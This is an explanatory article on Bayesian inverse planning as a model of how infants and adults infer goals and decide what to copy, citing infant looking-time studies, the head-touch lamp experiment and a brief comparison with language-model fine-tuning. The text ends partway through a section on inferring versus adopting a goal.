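# Bayesian inverse planning as a model of imitation in children and machines

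## What inverse planning is and what it predicts about copying

Inverse planning is a model of how an observer infers a person's goals from the person's actions. When people plan, they start with a goal and choose actions that will achieve it without too much trouble in their circumstances. The observer works backwards from the actions, assuming that the person planned roughly efficiently and using Bayes' rule, which revises beliefs in light of evidence, to judge which goals would make those actions likely. Cognitive scientists developed the model in the 2000s to explain how adults and infants interpret simple animations. Researchers have since used it to explain why children copy some parts of a demonstration and drop others. It also offers a way of thinking about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which also learn from examples of behaviour.

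The model addresses the problem that one action can fit many goals. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, give the example of a friend in a kitchen who pours water from a bottle into a cup. The friend may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, warm the cup, measure the water or just play with it, and the pouring alone doesn't show which. Vision poses a similar problem, because countless arrangements of solid objects could produce the same flat image on the retina. The visual system copes partly by assuming that light comes from above, which is usually true but can be false if, for example, there is a lamp on the floor. Goal attribution, which means inferring someone's goal from their behaviour, needs a similar kind of assumption.

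A learner who wants to copy a demonstrator has to work out which actions matter, since many are irrelevant to the task. A friend making coffee may also lean forward, smile at the smell of the beans and hum a tune. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of copying. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, define imitation as reproducing both the result and the way the demonstrator reached it. Copying only the result is called emulation, and it leaves the learner free to use other means. Overimitation is imitation that includes steps the result does not need. Children often overimitate, whereas chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, drop the steps they identify as irrelevant and go straight for the reward.

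In inverse planning, a learner decides what to copy by inferring the demonstrator's goal. An end-only goal specifies a result and leaves the means open, while other goals also specify how the person must reach the result. A learner who thinks the method was part of the goal has a reason to copy it even if it is awkward, but one who attributes an end-only goal does not.

### From the intentional stance to a Bayesian model

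The idea that people understand behaviour by presuming it rational owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described how to predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly.

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed a simpler version for infants, the teleological stance, which explains an action by the end it serves. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, illustrate it with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. The first is that it crossed to get to the other side. The second is that it wanted to be on the other side, which mentions a state of mind. On their account, one-year-olds can manage with the first kind of answer, which relates an action,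 an end state and the constraints of the situation. It follows a principle of rational action, under which an end state explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach it that the constraints allow. Their evidence came from infants who watched a circle jump over a wall. They argue that children start to use beliefs and desires later, when they have to make sense of people who are mistaken or pretending.

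Under the principle as stated, a goal either justifies an action or does not. But people make mistakes, and often several goals would justify what they did. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe argued that goal attribution is too uncertain for deduction, and replaced the principle with a calculation of probabilities. They based the name "inverse planning" on the saying that vision is inverse graphics.

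Computer scientists had meanwhile been working on a closely related problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which is to recover a reward function (a numerical score that an agent is trying to maximise) from the agent's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published in 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had already identified the central difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later put a prior over reward functions and used essentially the same rule for choosing actions as Baker and colleagues. The psychological model differs mostly in the kind of goal it considers. A reward function can assign any number to any state, while the goals that people attribute to one another tend to concern objects, other agents, subgoals and preferred routes.

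### The model step by step

The observer starts with a set of candidate goals and a prior, P(goal | world), which is the probability of each goal before the evidence. "World" means the circumstances, such as where the walls are or whether the demonstrator's hands are free. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, an end-only goal is a destination, and a goal that includes the means is a destination plus a spot the path must cross. Their prior favours end-only goals by a fixed factor. Because there are far more combinations of destination and route than destinations alone, each combination starts with very little probability.

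For each goal, every action has a value, which is the expected value of the state it leads to minus the cost of the action:

Q(state, action) = Σ P(next state | state, action, world) × V(next state) − C(action)

The sum is over the possible next states. In a maze, V is the negative of the total penalty the agent will incur before reaching its goal. Q is the negative of the total penalty for reaching the goal starting with a given move.

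The third ingredient is the choice rule, which turns values into probabilities:

P(action | state, goal, world) ∝ exp(β × Q(state, action))

To get probabilities, one divides by the sum of the same expression over all the actions open to the agent. A constraint is a circumstance that removes some of these actions or makes them harder to carry out, so it changes the alternatives the agent was choosing between. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks its best action. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best one. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, point out that β competes with the set of goals as an explanation of behavior. An observer can attribute a detour to a slip, which a low β permits, or to a goal that makes the detour worthwhile. Someone deciding what to copy would have reason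 to leave out the detour in the first case and to copy it in the second.

Bayes' rule then combines the parts:

P(goal | actions, world) ∝ P(actions | goal, world) × P(goal | world)

The first term on the right is the likelihood, which is how probable the actions are if the person has that goal. The left-hand side is the posterior, which is how probable the goal is given those actions. The likelihoods of successive steps multiply, as do those of separate demonstrations.

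Finally, the observer can predict what the person will do in a new situation by working out what each goal would lead to there and averaging, with the posterior as weights:

P(new action | new world, observed actions) = Σ P(new action | goal, new world) × P(goal | observed actions, world)

Researchers still use this approach with few changes. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same exponential choice rule and infers the agent's beliefs along with its goals. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) sets β to 0.5 in advance and uses that value in four experiments. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends the approach to pairs of people and uses a language model to supply context-specific parts of the calculation.

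### Two cafés and a closed road

Suppose a walker heading for one of two cafés comes to a fork. Reaching café A takes 2 units of effort by the left road and 6 by the right. Reaching café B takes 6 by the left and 2 by the right. The observer starts out thinking the two cafés are equally likely destinations and sets β at 0.5.

The walker turns left. A walker bound for café A makes that turn with probability exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−3)), or 0.88, and one bound for café B makes it with probability 0.12. With equal priors, the posterior probability that the walker is bound for A is 0.88.

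Now suppose that roadworks have closed the right road, and the observer knows it. A walker bound for either café will turn left with probability 1, so the left turn no longer favours either one and the probability of A stays at 0.5. The walker moves the same way as when the right road was open, and the observer's conclusion differs only because the walker could not have turned right.

This is an instance of explaining away, the drop in support for one cause of an observation when another cause is found to account for it. The drop is easier to see if the observer does not know about the roadworks at first, but knows that the right road is closed one day in five, whatever the walker's plans. On seeing the left turn, the observer gives café A a probability of 0.75, a little below 0.88, because a closure might be responsible. When a neighbour then mentions that the road is closed, but says nothing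 about the walker, the probability falls to 0.5.

Adding one more kind of goal extends the example to copying. Suppose we know that the walker wants café B, which is easy to reach by the right road, but the walker turns left. The turn may have been a slip, or the walker may want to reach B by the left road, for the view. Let the prior probability of this second goal, which includes the means, be 0.05. Only the left road satisfies it, so the left turn has a probability of 1 under this goal, against 0.12 under the end-only goal. A learner now adopts whatever goal the walker had and sets out for café B with both roads open. The chance that the learner also turns left is the average in the prediction formula, with the learner's own situation as the new world.

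| Left turns observed | Right road open: probability that the goal includes the left road | Right road open: chance that the learner goes left | Right road closed: probability that the goal includes the left road | Right road closed: chance that the learner goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Three identical detours make copying nearly certain if the direct road is open, but if it is closed, the learner could watch a hundred and learn nothing about which road the walker prefers. Infants who saw an adult light a lamp with her forehead faced much the same problem. Her hands were either free, like the open road, or occupied, like the closed one.

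The table assumes that the learner adopts the demonstrator's goal, which does not follow from inverse planning. Someone can understand why the walker went left without wanting to do the same. Several accounts of overimitation emphasize this step. Rizvanović and colleagues describe an experiment in which children aged four and five saw an efficient and an inefficient way to open a puzzle box. The children used the inefficient way more often when the person who had demonstrated it was in the room, and tended to use the efficient one when alone. The demonstrator's later presence gave them no new evidence about the goal of the demonstration. A desire to be like the demonstrator fits the result better, and the model would have to include that desire among the learner's own goals.

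### How well the model matches adult observers

Testing graded predictions requires more precise answers than infants can give, so Baker and colleagues tested adults. In the 2005 experiment, sixteen people heard that a cartoon mouse usually took a more or less direct route to a piece of cheese, then watched it run there from different starting points. In one series of four runs, the mouse took direct routes. In the other, it always went first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box. The opening run was the same in both series. After each run, the observers rated which of two paths the mouse would take from a new starting point. At first, observers of both series expected the direct path, but those watching the detours leaned further towards the indirect one with every run.

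Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) followed this with three larger experiments in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. One comparison resembles the example of the café with the closed road. A circle travelled around a wall towards one of three possible destinations, A, B or C. When the wall was solid, people thought A and B were about equally likely while the circle was going around it. When the wall had a gap that the circle passed by, they rated B much lower on the same path, since a circle heading for B could have gone straight through.

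The best version of the model correlated with people's ratings at 0.97 in that experiment, but a crude rule based only on the latest movement reached 0.96, so the high correlation alone is not decisive. The two differed mainly on trials where the latest movement was ambiguous and the earlier path was informative, and on those trials people behaved as the model predicts. The experiment on predicting new paths showed much larger differences. The correlation was 0.96 for a model with subgoals, 0.54 for an extension of the crude rule, and about zero for a model in which agents have only one fixed destination.

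Modelers have some freedom in these fits. The best value of β was 2 in one experiment, 0.5 in another and 5 in the third, and the winning set of goals changed from goals that can switch midway to goals with a subgoal. Baker and colleagues answer that the winning set was each time the one that made the displays themselves most probable, so a good reasoner would have chosen it too. That is a fair reply, but anyone applying inverse planning to a new case has to specify the goals and priors before the model predicts much, and with enough freedom in choosing them could fit almost any result.

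The fits also don't show what goes on inside the observer. Csibra and Gergely compare teleological reasoning with two other mechanisms: association, in which the observer has learned that an action tends to lead to an effect, and simulation, in which the observer asks "what would I want if I did that?" All three work when the observer watches someone load a familiar coffee machine. Association fails when the action is new or the usual means is unavailable, and simulation has trouble with agents unlike the observer. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum acknowledge that their equations could describe either a theory of rational action or a simulation of the observer's own planning. Inverse planning is best taken as a description of which conclusions follow from which evidence, and a system could fit that description without containing anything that resembles the equations.

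### How a language model learns from demonstrations

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of writing and code. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the text that actually comes next a little more probable. The resulting model can continue many kinds of text in the manner of many kinds of author. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, each typically consisting of a prompt, such as a user's request, and a response. The algorithm now adjusts the weights to make that response more probable after that prompt. The prompts in these examples are called training prompts, and they may look quite different from the prompts people type after training.

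Each fine-tuning example can serve as a demonstration, with the response as the behaviour and the prompt as its circumstances. A researcher can therefore change the circumstances and keep the behaviour fixed by rewriting only the prompts. The candidate explanations are the sorts of author who would write that response to that prompt, and pretraining has presumably made some sorts more available to the model than others. But fine-tuning doesn't explicitly apply Bayes' rule. It changes the weights to make the responses more probable, and experiments have to establish whether the result resembles an inference about the author.

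### Four predictions about copying

Applied to a learner who adopts the goal it infers, the model makes four predictions that one can test on children and machines alike.

1. Constraints weaken inferences about goals. If the circumstances forced an odd action, or made it the cheapest one available, the action gives little support to any special goal behind it, and learners should copy it less. A learner that reproduces whatever it observes would copy equally often either way. The prediction applies only to constraints that bear on the choice in question: roadworks on some other street should make no difference.

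2. Priors decide when demonstrations are ambiguous. If two goals make an action equally likely, the learner is left with whatever it thought before. Even a fairly informative action can lose to a strong prior. Had the observer given café A a probability of only 0.1 at the outset, the left turn on the open road would have raised it to 0.45, and B would still be the better guess. Learners with different histories should therefore draw different lessons from the same demonstration.

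3. Evidence accumulates by degrees. Repeated demonstrations should shift copying gradually, and a costly detour should shift it more than a slight one. Repetition should have this effect only when the rival goals give the action different probabilities.

4. Learners transfer the inferred goal, not the movement. Suppose that an observer with equal priors has seen the walker turn left on the open road, and the walker next sets out from the far side of town, where the right road is the short way to A and the left road the short way to B. The model gives a right turn a probability of 0.79. A learner that had stored only the movement would expect another left.

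## Infants watching a circle jump over a wall

In 1995, ten years before the Bayesian model, Gergely, Csibra and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on whether observers carry over a goal or a movement. One-year-olds watched a circle jump over a wall to reach another object. The researchers then removed the wall. Infants who had only remembered the movement should have expected another jump, while infants who had worked out the goal should have expected the circle to go straight to the other object.

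### Measuring expectations by looking

One-year-olds can't rate probabilities on a scale, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. Infants lose interest in an event that keeps repeating and tend to look longer at one that is new or surprising. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, describe a typical procedure. An infant sits on a parent's lap and watches the same kind of animation repeatedly on a screen, while the parent keeps their eyes shut. Each trial ends when the infant looks away for two consecutive seconds or has looked for sixty seconds in total. The infant has habituated once looking time over the latest three trials falls below half that of the first three. The test then begins, with two new events alternating on the screen. The person timing the looks watches the infant's face and doesn't know which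 event is playing.

Infants may look longer at a test event because they expected it less, which is the usual interpretation, or only because it looks less familiar. Gergely and colleagues designed a test to distinguish these explanations. The circle took either the old curved path, which no longer served a purpose, or a new straight one. If infants simply preferred new sights, they should have looked longer at the straight path.

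One group of infants had seen the circle jump over walls of various heights, always by nearly the shortest route. A second group had seen the same curved movement with no wall in the way. Both groups then saw the circle take a curved path and a straight path, with nothing to jump over. According to Baker and colleagues, the first group looked longer at the curved path, while the second looked equally at both. The first group had apparently understood the jump as a way of getting past the wall, and expected the circle to stop jumping once the wall no longer blocked it.

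Later experiments found similar reactions in infants of about six months. Baker and colleagues report that one-year-olds could also infer the circle's surroundings, action or goal from the other two. The review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes a study in which six- to eight-month-olds watched people reach for things. The infants looked longer when someone needlessly moved other objects first than when an arm bent around an obstacle in a way that no real arm could.

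### How the model accounts for the jump

Baker and colleagues simulated this experiment in 2005. When a wall blocks the way, the curved path is about the shortest one available. The goal of only reaching the other object, which has the higher prior, explains that path well and so remains more probable. Without the wall, an agent with this goal would be unlikely to take the curved path. A goal that includes a point on the curve makes the same path probable, and this can outweigh that goal's low prior.

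A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the circle either goes straight or jumps, that a needless jump takes 3 extra units of effort, and that β is 1. A circle whose only goal is to reach the end makes a needless jump with probability 0.05. Suppose also that a more complex goal, which includes passing through a high point, has a prior of 0.02 and can be satisfied only by jumping. If a wall forces the circle to jump, the jump has probability 1 under either goal, so the probability of the more complex goal stays at 0.02. The probability that the circle jumps again once the wall is gone is 0.07. If there was never a wall, one jump raises the probability of the more complex goal from 0.02 to 0.30, and a second raises it to 0.90. The probability of another jump is 0.33 after the first and 0.91 after the second.

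Baker and colleagues' own simulation, on a grid with many small steps, gave the straight path a far higher probability when there had been an obstacle, and gave the two paths nearly equal probabilities when there had not. This matches the infants' behavior only qualitatively. The simulation reproduces which group had a preference and in which direction, but does not predict looking times.

The tie between the paths also depends on how many needless jumps have been observed. In the simplified version, it occurs somewhere between one jump and two, after which the curved path is more probable. To keep the paths tied after six jumps, the prior for the complex goal would have to be around one in a hundred million. In a second simulation in the same article, the curved path did become more probable after three unexplained detours. On this account, infants who have watched a needless jump until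 they are bored with it should be surprised when the circle goes straight.

Perhaps those infants had concluded that the circle had no goal. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* cites several studies suggesting that inefficient movement can stop infants aged seven to twelve months from seeing an action as goal-directed. The 2005 model could not represent this possibility, because every agent in it had a goal. Baker and colleagues hoped to add irrational and random agents, among other extensions.

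### Putting numbers on the judgements of adults

In three maze experiments in 2009, Baker and colleagues told adults that the moving circle was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, sixteen people saw the alien partway through its journey and judged which of three marked destinations it was heading for. In the second, sixteen people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which destination the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. In the third, twenty-three people saw up to four complete journeys and predicted the alien's route from a new starting place.

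The researchers compared three assumptions about what goals an alien could have and the crude rule based on the latest movement. The table shows how each correlated with people's judgements.

| Assumption | Goal judged during the journey | Goal judged afterwards | New route predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed destination | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Destination can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
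| Destination with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The version of the model in which destinations can change matched people's judgments best in the first two experiments. In the second, the versions with a constant goal had to give the same answer for every point on a path, whereas people's answers shifted along it. The version with subgoals did best in the third. If four journeys all detour through the same spot, the version with changeable destinations treats the detours as unrelated changes of destination and predicts more unrelated changes.

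Adults' judgements clearly departed from the simplest version of the model, in which the destination is fixed, when the alien seemed to change its mind. After it passed up the short cut through the wall to destination B, people thought A was more likely. When it then turned towards B, they switched to B at once, but the model still gave A the higher probability because of the earlier evidence. The fixed-destination model can account for such a path only by treating the alien as erratic, with a low β. Allowing goals to change fixes the problem but adds another parameter to fit, the probability of a change at each step.

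The third experiment included an adult version of the infant study. Some of the alien's journeys bent around a wall, and all of these passed through the same spot. People didn't conclude that the alien wanted to visit the spot, since the wall explained the bend. They did conclude this when the alien went out of its way to pass through a spot, whether or not the maze had a wall. They were more confident when the detour was longer and when they had seen more journeys. The subgoal model predicted all of these judgments.

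### Six-month-olds and a very low barrier

Infants could pass the 1995 test without any notion of cost. They might know only that agents move straight toward their goals when nothing is in the way. Or they might notice during the experiment that this particular circle moves efficiently, or that it jumps just high enough to clear whatever is in front of it.

Liu and Spelke tested these possibilities on six-month-olds, using a red ball with a smiling face. In their first experiment, the ball jumped over tall barriers to reach a cone. The test barrier was very low, and the ball either made a low jump over it or leapt as high as before. Neither path was straight, so a rule about straight lines could not distinguish them. The twenty infants looked at the high leap for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low jump for 11.4. Another twenty infants saw the same movements with the barrier beyond the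 cone, out of the ball's way. They showed no clear preference, at 11.2 seconds for the high leap and 12.8 for the low jump, so a liking for high or fast movement can't explain the first result. However, the difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out one infant who had an unusually large effect on the result.

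In the third experiment, twenty infants first saw the ball jump when it had no need to, and then saw it face a low barrier for the first time. They too looked longer at a high leap than at a low one, 12.5 seconds against 10.2. This experiment was the most informative because the infants had never seen the ball act efficiently, and so had no chance to learn that its jumps matched its barriers. Liu and Spelke conclude that infants already assume that agents limit their effort, and apply this assumption whenever an agent meets a new constraint.

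This is a problem for the 2005 explanation of the group that saw no wall. If infants had decided that the ball wanted to pass through some point high in the air, they should have expected it to keep doing so over the low barrier. In the simulation, an agent kept one goal throughout, although Baker and colleagues allowed that real goals may vary between environments. Infants might give up on explaining the ball's movement while it has no reason to jump, and start afresh when there is a barrier to jump over.

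### Ten-month-olds and the price of a goal

To expect a circle to go straight, an infant only has to know its goal and plan a route forwards. Shari Liu, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Elizabeth Spelke wanted to know whether infants could also work backwards, from the effort an agent makes to how much it wants something. They tested eighty ten-month-olds. Liu, Ullman and colleagues, in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), describe the agent's choices with a simple equation:

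U = R − C

U is the utility of reaching a goal by some action, R is the reward of the goal, and C is the cost of the action.

In the first experiment, a cartoon agent could visit two characters. To reach the first, it jumped a low barrier but turned back at a medium one. To reach the second, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back at a high one. Suppose the barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, and the agent jumps whenever the reward exceeds the effort. The first character must then be worth between 1 and 2 units to the agent, and the second between 2 and 3. The agent visited one character as often as the other, and refused them equally often, so an infant who only counted visits would have no grounds for predicting which one it would choose.

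In the test, the agent stood between the two characters on level ground and went to one of them. Infants looked longer when it chose the character it had made less effort to reach. To check that the infants weren't just responding to the height or length of the jumps, the researchers repeated the experiment with ramps of different steepness and with gaps of different widths. At the start of the gap experiment, infants saw a ball roll off each edge and shatter.

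| Obstacle | Number of infants | Seconds looking when the agent chose the character it had made less effort to reach | Seconds looking when it chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 | 21.8 |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 | 27.1 |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 | 17.5 |

The three experiments found effects in the same direction, and the researchers had fixed their sample sizes and analyses beforehand. They also compared a full inverse-planning model with simpler ones that used only costs, only rewards, or specific visible cues such as distance. Only the full model could explain both these results and earlier ones.

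This is better evidence for inverse planning than the jumping circle, because the infants had to infer something about the agent that they couldn't see and use it to predict a choice in a new situation. But it concerns how much the agent wants each goal, and doesn't show whether infants of this age would treat an odd method as part of a goal.

### Three-month-olds in sticky mittens

Three-month-old infants can't yet reach for an object and pick it up. Some psychologists think people learn to understand others' actions by performing similar ones. If so, infants this young should see no goal in someone else's reach. In *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) gave twenty infants of this age three minutes with Velcro-covered mittens and toys, so they could pick up a toy by swiping at it. Another twenty wore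 mittens without Velcro, and twenty more had no practice.

All sixty infants then watched a person reach in an arc over a barrier to fetch a ball. After the barrier was removed, the infants who had worn sticky mittens looked longer at an arching reach than at a direct one. The other two groups showed no significant preference and, if anything, looked longer at the direct reach, which was new to them. In a follow-up with fifty-two infants, all given sticky mittens, the infants looked longer at the arching reach only if a barrier had originally made the arc necessary.

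Practice involved no barriers, so the infants could hardly have learned from it that people reach around obstacles by the shortest route. Skerry and colleagues suggest that practice taught them what reaching is likely to bring about, which an observer needs to know to infer a goal from an action. This is the term P(next state | state, action, world) in the formula for Q. Infants who have never picked anything up may not know that a hand touching a ball can carry it away. Practice might also have raised their prior that people want objects. Either way, the infants would already have assumed that people act efficiently, but been unable to apply that assumption to reaching.

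Later work suggests that practice may not be necessary. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tested 152 three-month-olds. The infants showed no strong preference between efficient and inefficient reaches when the person picked an object up, but they looked longer at the inefficient reach when touching the object changed its state. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, also found that three-month-olds could attribute goals to reaches before learning to reach. Woo objects to the idea that infants learn about goals from their own movements, because it is unclear how infants who experience only light, sound and motion would discover that they have goals themselves.

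Even much older children can miss an inefficiency if they don't know how much effort an action takes. According to *Children do not distinguish efficient from inefficient actions during observation*, preschoolers who watched someone grasp a hammer to pound a peg showed no sign, in their gaze, pupils or brain activity, of telling an efficient grip from an awkward one. Adults distinguished the grips on every measure. Children of that age also have trouble planning such actions themselves, so inverse planning would predict this result, because an observer who can't work out that a grip will become awkward has no reason to find it odd.

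### Is it surprise or just novelty?

Critics of looking-time studies have long argued that the samples are too small and that infants may be reacting to what is visually new. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) addressed both complaints by combining 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. The studies concerned either solid objects or the actions of agents, and included those of Liu and Spelke and of Skerry and colleagues, but not the 1995 experiment.

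Kunin and colleagues measured the effects of visual novelty and surprise within the same studies. They measured novelty as the increase in looking time from the last habituation trial to the first expected test event, which always contained something new to see. They measured surprise as the further increase from the first expected event to the first unexpected one. Novelty added 1.7 seconds and surprise added 2.1, but the two effects were not statistically different.

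Different factors influenced infants' reactions to surprising events and to visual novelty, which suggests that surprise is not just a response to novelty. Infants who habituated faster reacted more to visual novelty but no more to surprising events. Reactions to surprising events were smaller in studies of older infants, but age did not predict reactions to novelty. The surprise effect was also about as large in studies where, as with the jumping circle, the expected event was more visually novel than the surprising one. Kunin and colleagues point out that comparisons between studies can mislead, because researchers may design simpler displays for younger infants. The habituation result is firmer because it held among individual infants.

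Some studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. One of two tests for publication bias showed signs of it, and correcting for it reduced the surprise effect from 0.29 standard deviations to 0.17, which is small but still reliably above zero.

Large replications of other well-known infant studies have been less successful. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019) reports a multi-laboratory attempt to replicate the finding that eleven-month-olds look ahead to the object a hand grasped earlier, even after that object has swapped places with another. Infants in the replication instead looked ahead along the hand's old path. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories tested whether infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down. The analysis covered 567 infants, including a comparison group who saw characters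 push an inanimate object up or down. Among those who saw the helper, 49 per cent chose it, no different from chance. Neither project used the obstacle task, and looking ahead or choosing between two characters may depend on different abilities from looking longer at a surprising event. Still, the evidence from the obstacle experiments would be stronger if dozens of laboratories had replicated them too.

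### Why seconds don't translate into probabilities

Looking times can show that infants expect one event more than another, but they are a poor measure of how much more. Ten-month-olds looked at the less expected choice for 31 seconds in the ramp experiment and 23 in the gap experiment, which doesn't imply that they thought it less probable after ramps. Looking time also depends on the infant's age, the display and how bored the infant has become. Kunin and colleagues found that surprise is better described as multiplying looking time by about 1.25 than as adding a fixed number of seconds. Estimating a probability would still require knowing how surprise translates into looking time, and the direction of the results fits any rule in which infants look longer at less probable events.

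The inference about barriers has the same limitation. If the three barriers took 1, 10 and 100 units of effort to cross instead of 1, 2 and 3, the agent's choices would still imply that it prefers the character it made more effort to reach. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the infants' grasp of reward as ordinal, meaning that it ranks the goals without measuring how much their rewards differ.

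Equal looking is harder still to interpret. It may mean that infants think two paths equally likely, that they have no expectation, or that surprise at one path balances the visual novelty of the other. But ranking the paths by looking time can be a demanding test if the model predicts that the ranking will reverse. In the simplified calculation above, infants should look longer at the curved path after seeing one needless jump, but longer at the straight path after seeing several. An experiment that varied only the number of needless jumps could check this without converting looking times into probabilities.

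## Infants copying an adult who lights a lamp with her forehead

To find out what infants learn from a demonstration, psychologists hand them the object the adult used and watch what they do with it. In the best-known experiments of this kind, an adult leans forward and lights a lamp by pressing it with her forehead, an action called the head touch.

Andrew Meltzoff devised the task in the 1980s to study infants' memory. According to Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, 8 of the 12 fourteen-month-olds who had watched an adult touch the lamp with her head used their own heads a week later. No infant in the two control groups, who hadn't seen the head touch, did so. Copying the head touch is odd for infants who expect other people to be efficient, because a hand is easier to use and works better. In a later experiment,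 described in *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely found that only about two thirds of the infants who copied the head touch managed to light the lamp that way, whereas pressing it by hand always worked.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király argued in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* that infants copy a new method only if it looks like the most sensible one available. In their 2002 experiment, an adult pretended to be cold and put a blanket around her shoulders. For 13 infants, she let the blanket hang loosely and rested her hands on the table. For the other 14, she held it closed with both hands, so she couldn't press the lamp with them. She then lit the lamp with her forehead. A week later, 9 of the 13 infants who had seen her hands free copied the head touch (69 per cent), compared with 3 of the 14 who had seen her hands occupied (21 per cent).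 All 27 also pressed the lamp with their hands.

The infants' own hands were free in both conditions, so the difference must have come from the demonstration. Gergely and his colleagues called the pattern rational imitation, which means copying an unusual action more often when the demonstrator could have acted in the usual way.

Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, found a similar pattern with a toy dog and a cardboard house. An adult walked the dog up a path to the front door, paused, backed it away and made it leap down the chimney. The door was locked for half of the 32 infants and wide open for the other half, but the dog made the same movements either way. The adult then made sure that the door was open, pointed this out and gave the infant the dog. Over two rounds of demonstration and play, 13 of the 16 infants who had seen the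 open door used the chimney at least once, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen the locked door.

The difference arose mainly in the second round and was not statistically significant in the first. This fits inverse planning, in which repeating an indirect action adds evidence only if a direct one was available. But by the second round infants had also had a turn of their own, which may have contributed to the difference.

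### What free hands suggest about the goal

Baker and colleagues explain rational imitation by the goals that infants infer. An adult who only wants light would use her hands if they were free. If she uses her head even though her hands are free, her goal probably includes that method. If she is holding a blanket closed, her head is about the best option she has, so wanting light explains the action well.

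In the maze used to simulate the experiment, the model predicted a fourth detour after the agent had made three with no apparent reason. When an obstacle explained the same three detours, the model predicted that the agent would go straight once the path was clear.

Some invented numbers show how the calculation might go for the lamp itself. Suppose infants start out thinking there is a 0.2 probability that the adult's goal includes using her head, and a 0.8 probability that she only wants the lamp lit. If she wants to use her head, she makes a head touch with probability 0.95, whatever her hands are doing. If she only wants light, she makes one with probability 0.05 when her hands are free and 0.9 when they are occupied. The posterior probability that her goal includes using her head is then:

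Hands free: (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83

Hands occupied: (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.21

With occupied hands the probability hardly moves from its starting value of 0.2, because the blanket explains the head touch away.

### Can the model be tuned to fit anything?

The posterior of 0.21 matches the 21 per cent of infants who copied when the adult's hands were occupied, but 0.83 is higher than the 69 per cent who copied when they were free. If an adult who only wants light makes a head touch with probability 0.107 instead of 0.05 when her hands are free, the posterior falls to 0.69 and the model reproduces both percentages. However, nothing known about infants supports 0.107 over 0.05. An exact fit is easy to get because the example has four adjustable probabilities and only two results to match.

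Several critics have made this objection to Bayesian models of the mind in general. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis compared many of them to just-so stories in 2012, and Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis complained in 2013 that modellers make crucial choices after seeing the data. Defenders reply that a model is supported when it predicts new data with assumptions chosen beforehand. Baker and colleagues did some fitting even when they compared their 2005 model with adults' ratings. They used an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters to convert the model's probabilities into points on the rating scale. The curve could shift and stretch the predictions but not change their order, so the fitting could not have produced the prediction that people would become more confident with each detour.

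If infants think that an adult who only wants light is more likely to use her head when her hands are occupied, the model never predicts that they will copy the head touch more often in that case than when her hands are free, whatever numbers are chosen. So the model predicts the direction of the difference, but its size depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

The original experiment was also too small to distinguish 0.83 from the observed 0.69. With 9 of 13 infants copying, the true rate could plausibly be from about 42 to 87 per cent. Nor does a posterior of 0.83 by itself predict that 83 per cent of infants will copy. If every infant had calculated 0.83 and acted on the more probable goal, all of them would have copied. To get 83 per cent, one has to assume that infants start with different priors, or that each picks a goal at random in proportion to its probability.

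### Inferring a goal and adopting it

The calculation above treats the demonstration as one head touch, but in most later versions the adult repeated it three times. With the same invented numbers, and each touch counted as separate evidence, the posterior rises to 0.999 when her hands are free and only to 0.23 when they are occupied. Almost every infant in the hands-free group should then have worked out that she wanted to use her head, but about a third of them didn't copy her.

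Perhaps they understood her goal and didn't share it. The chance of copying is then the product of two probabilities:

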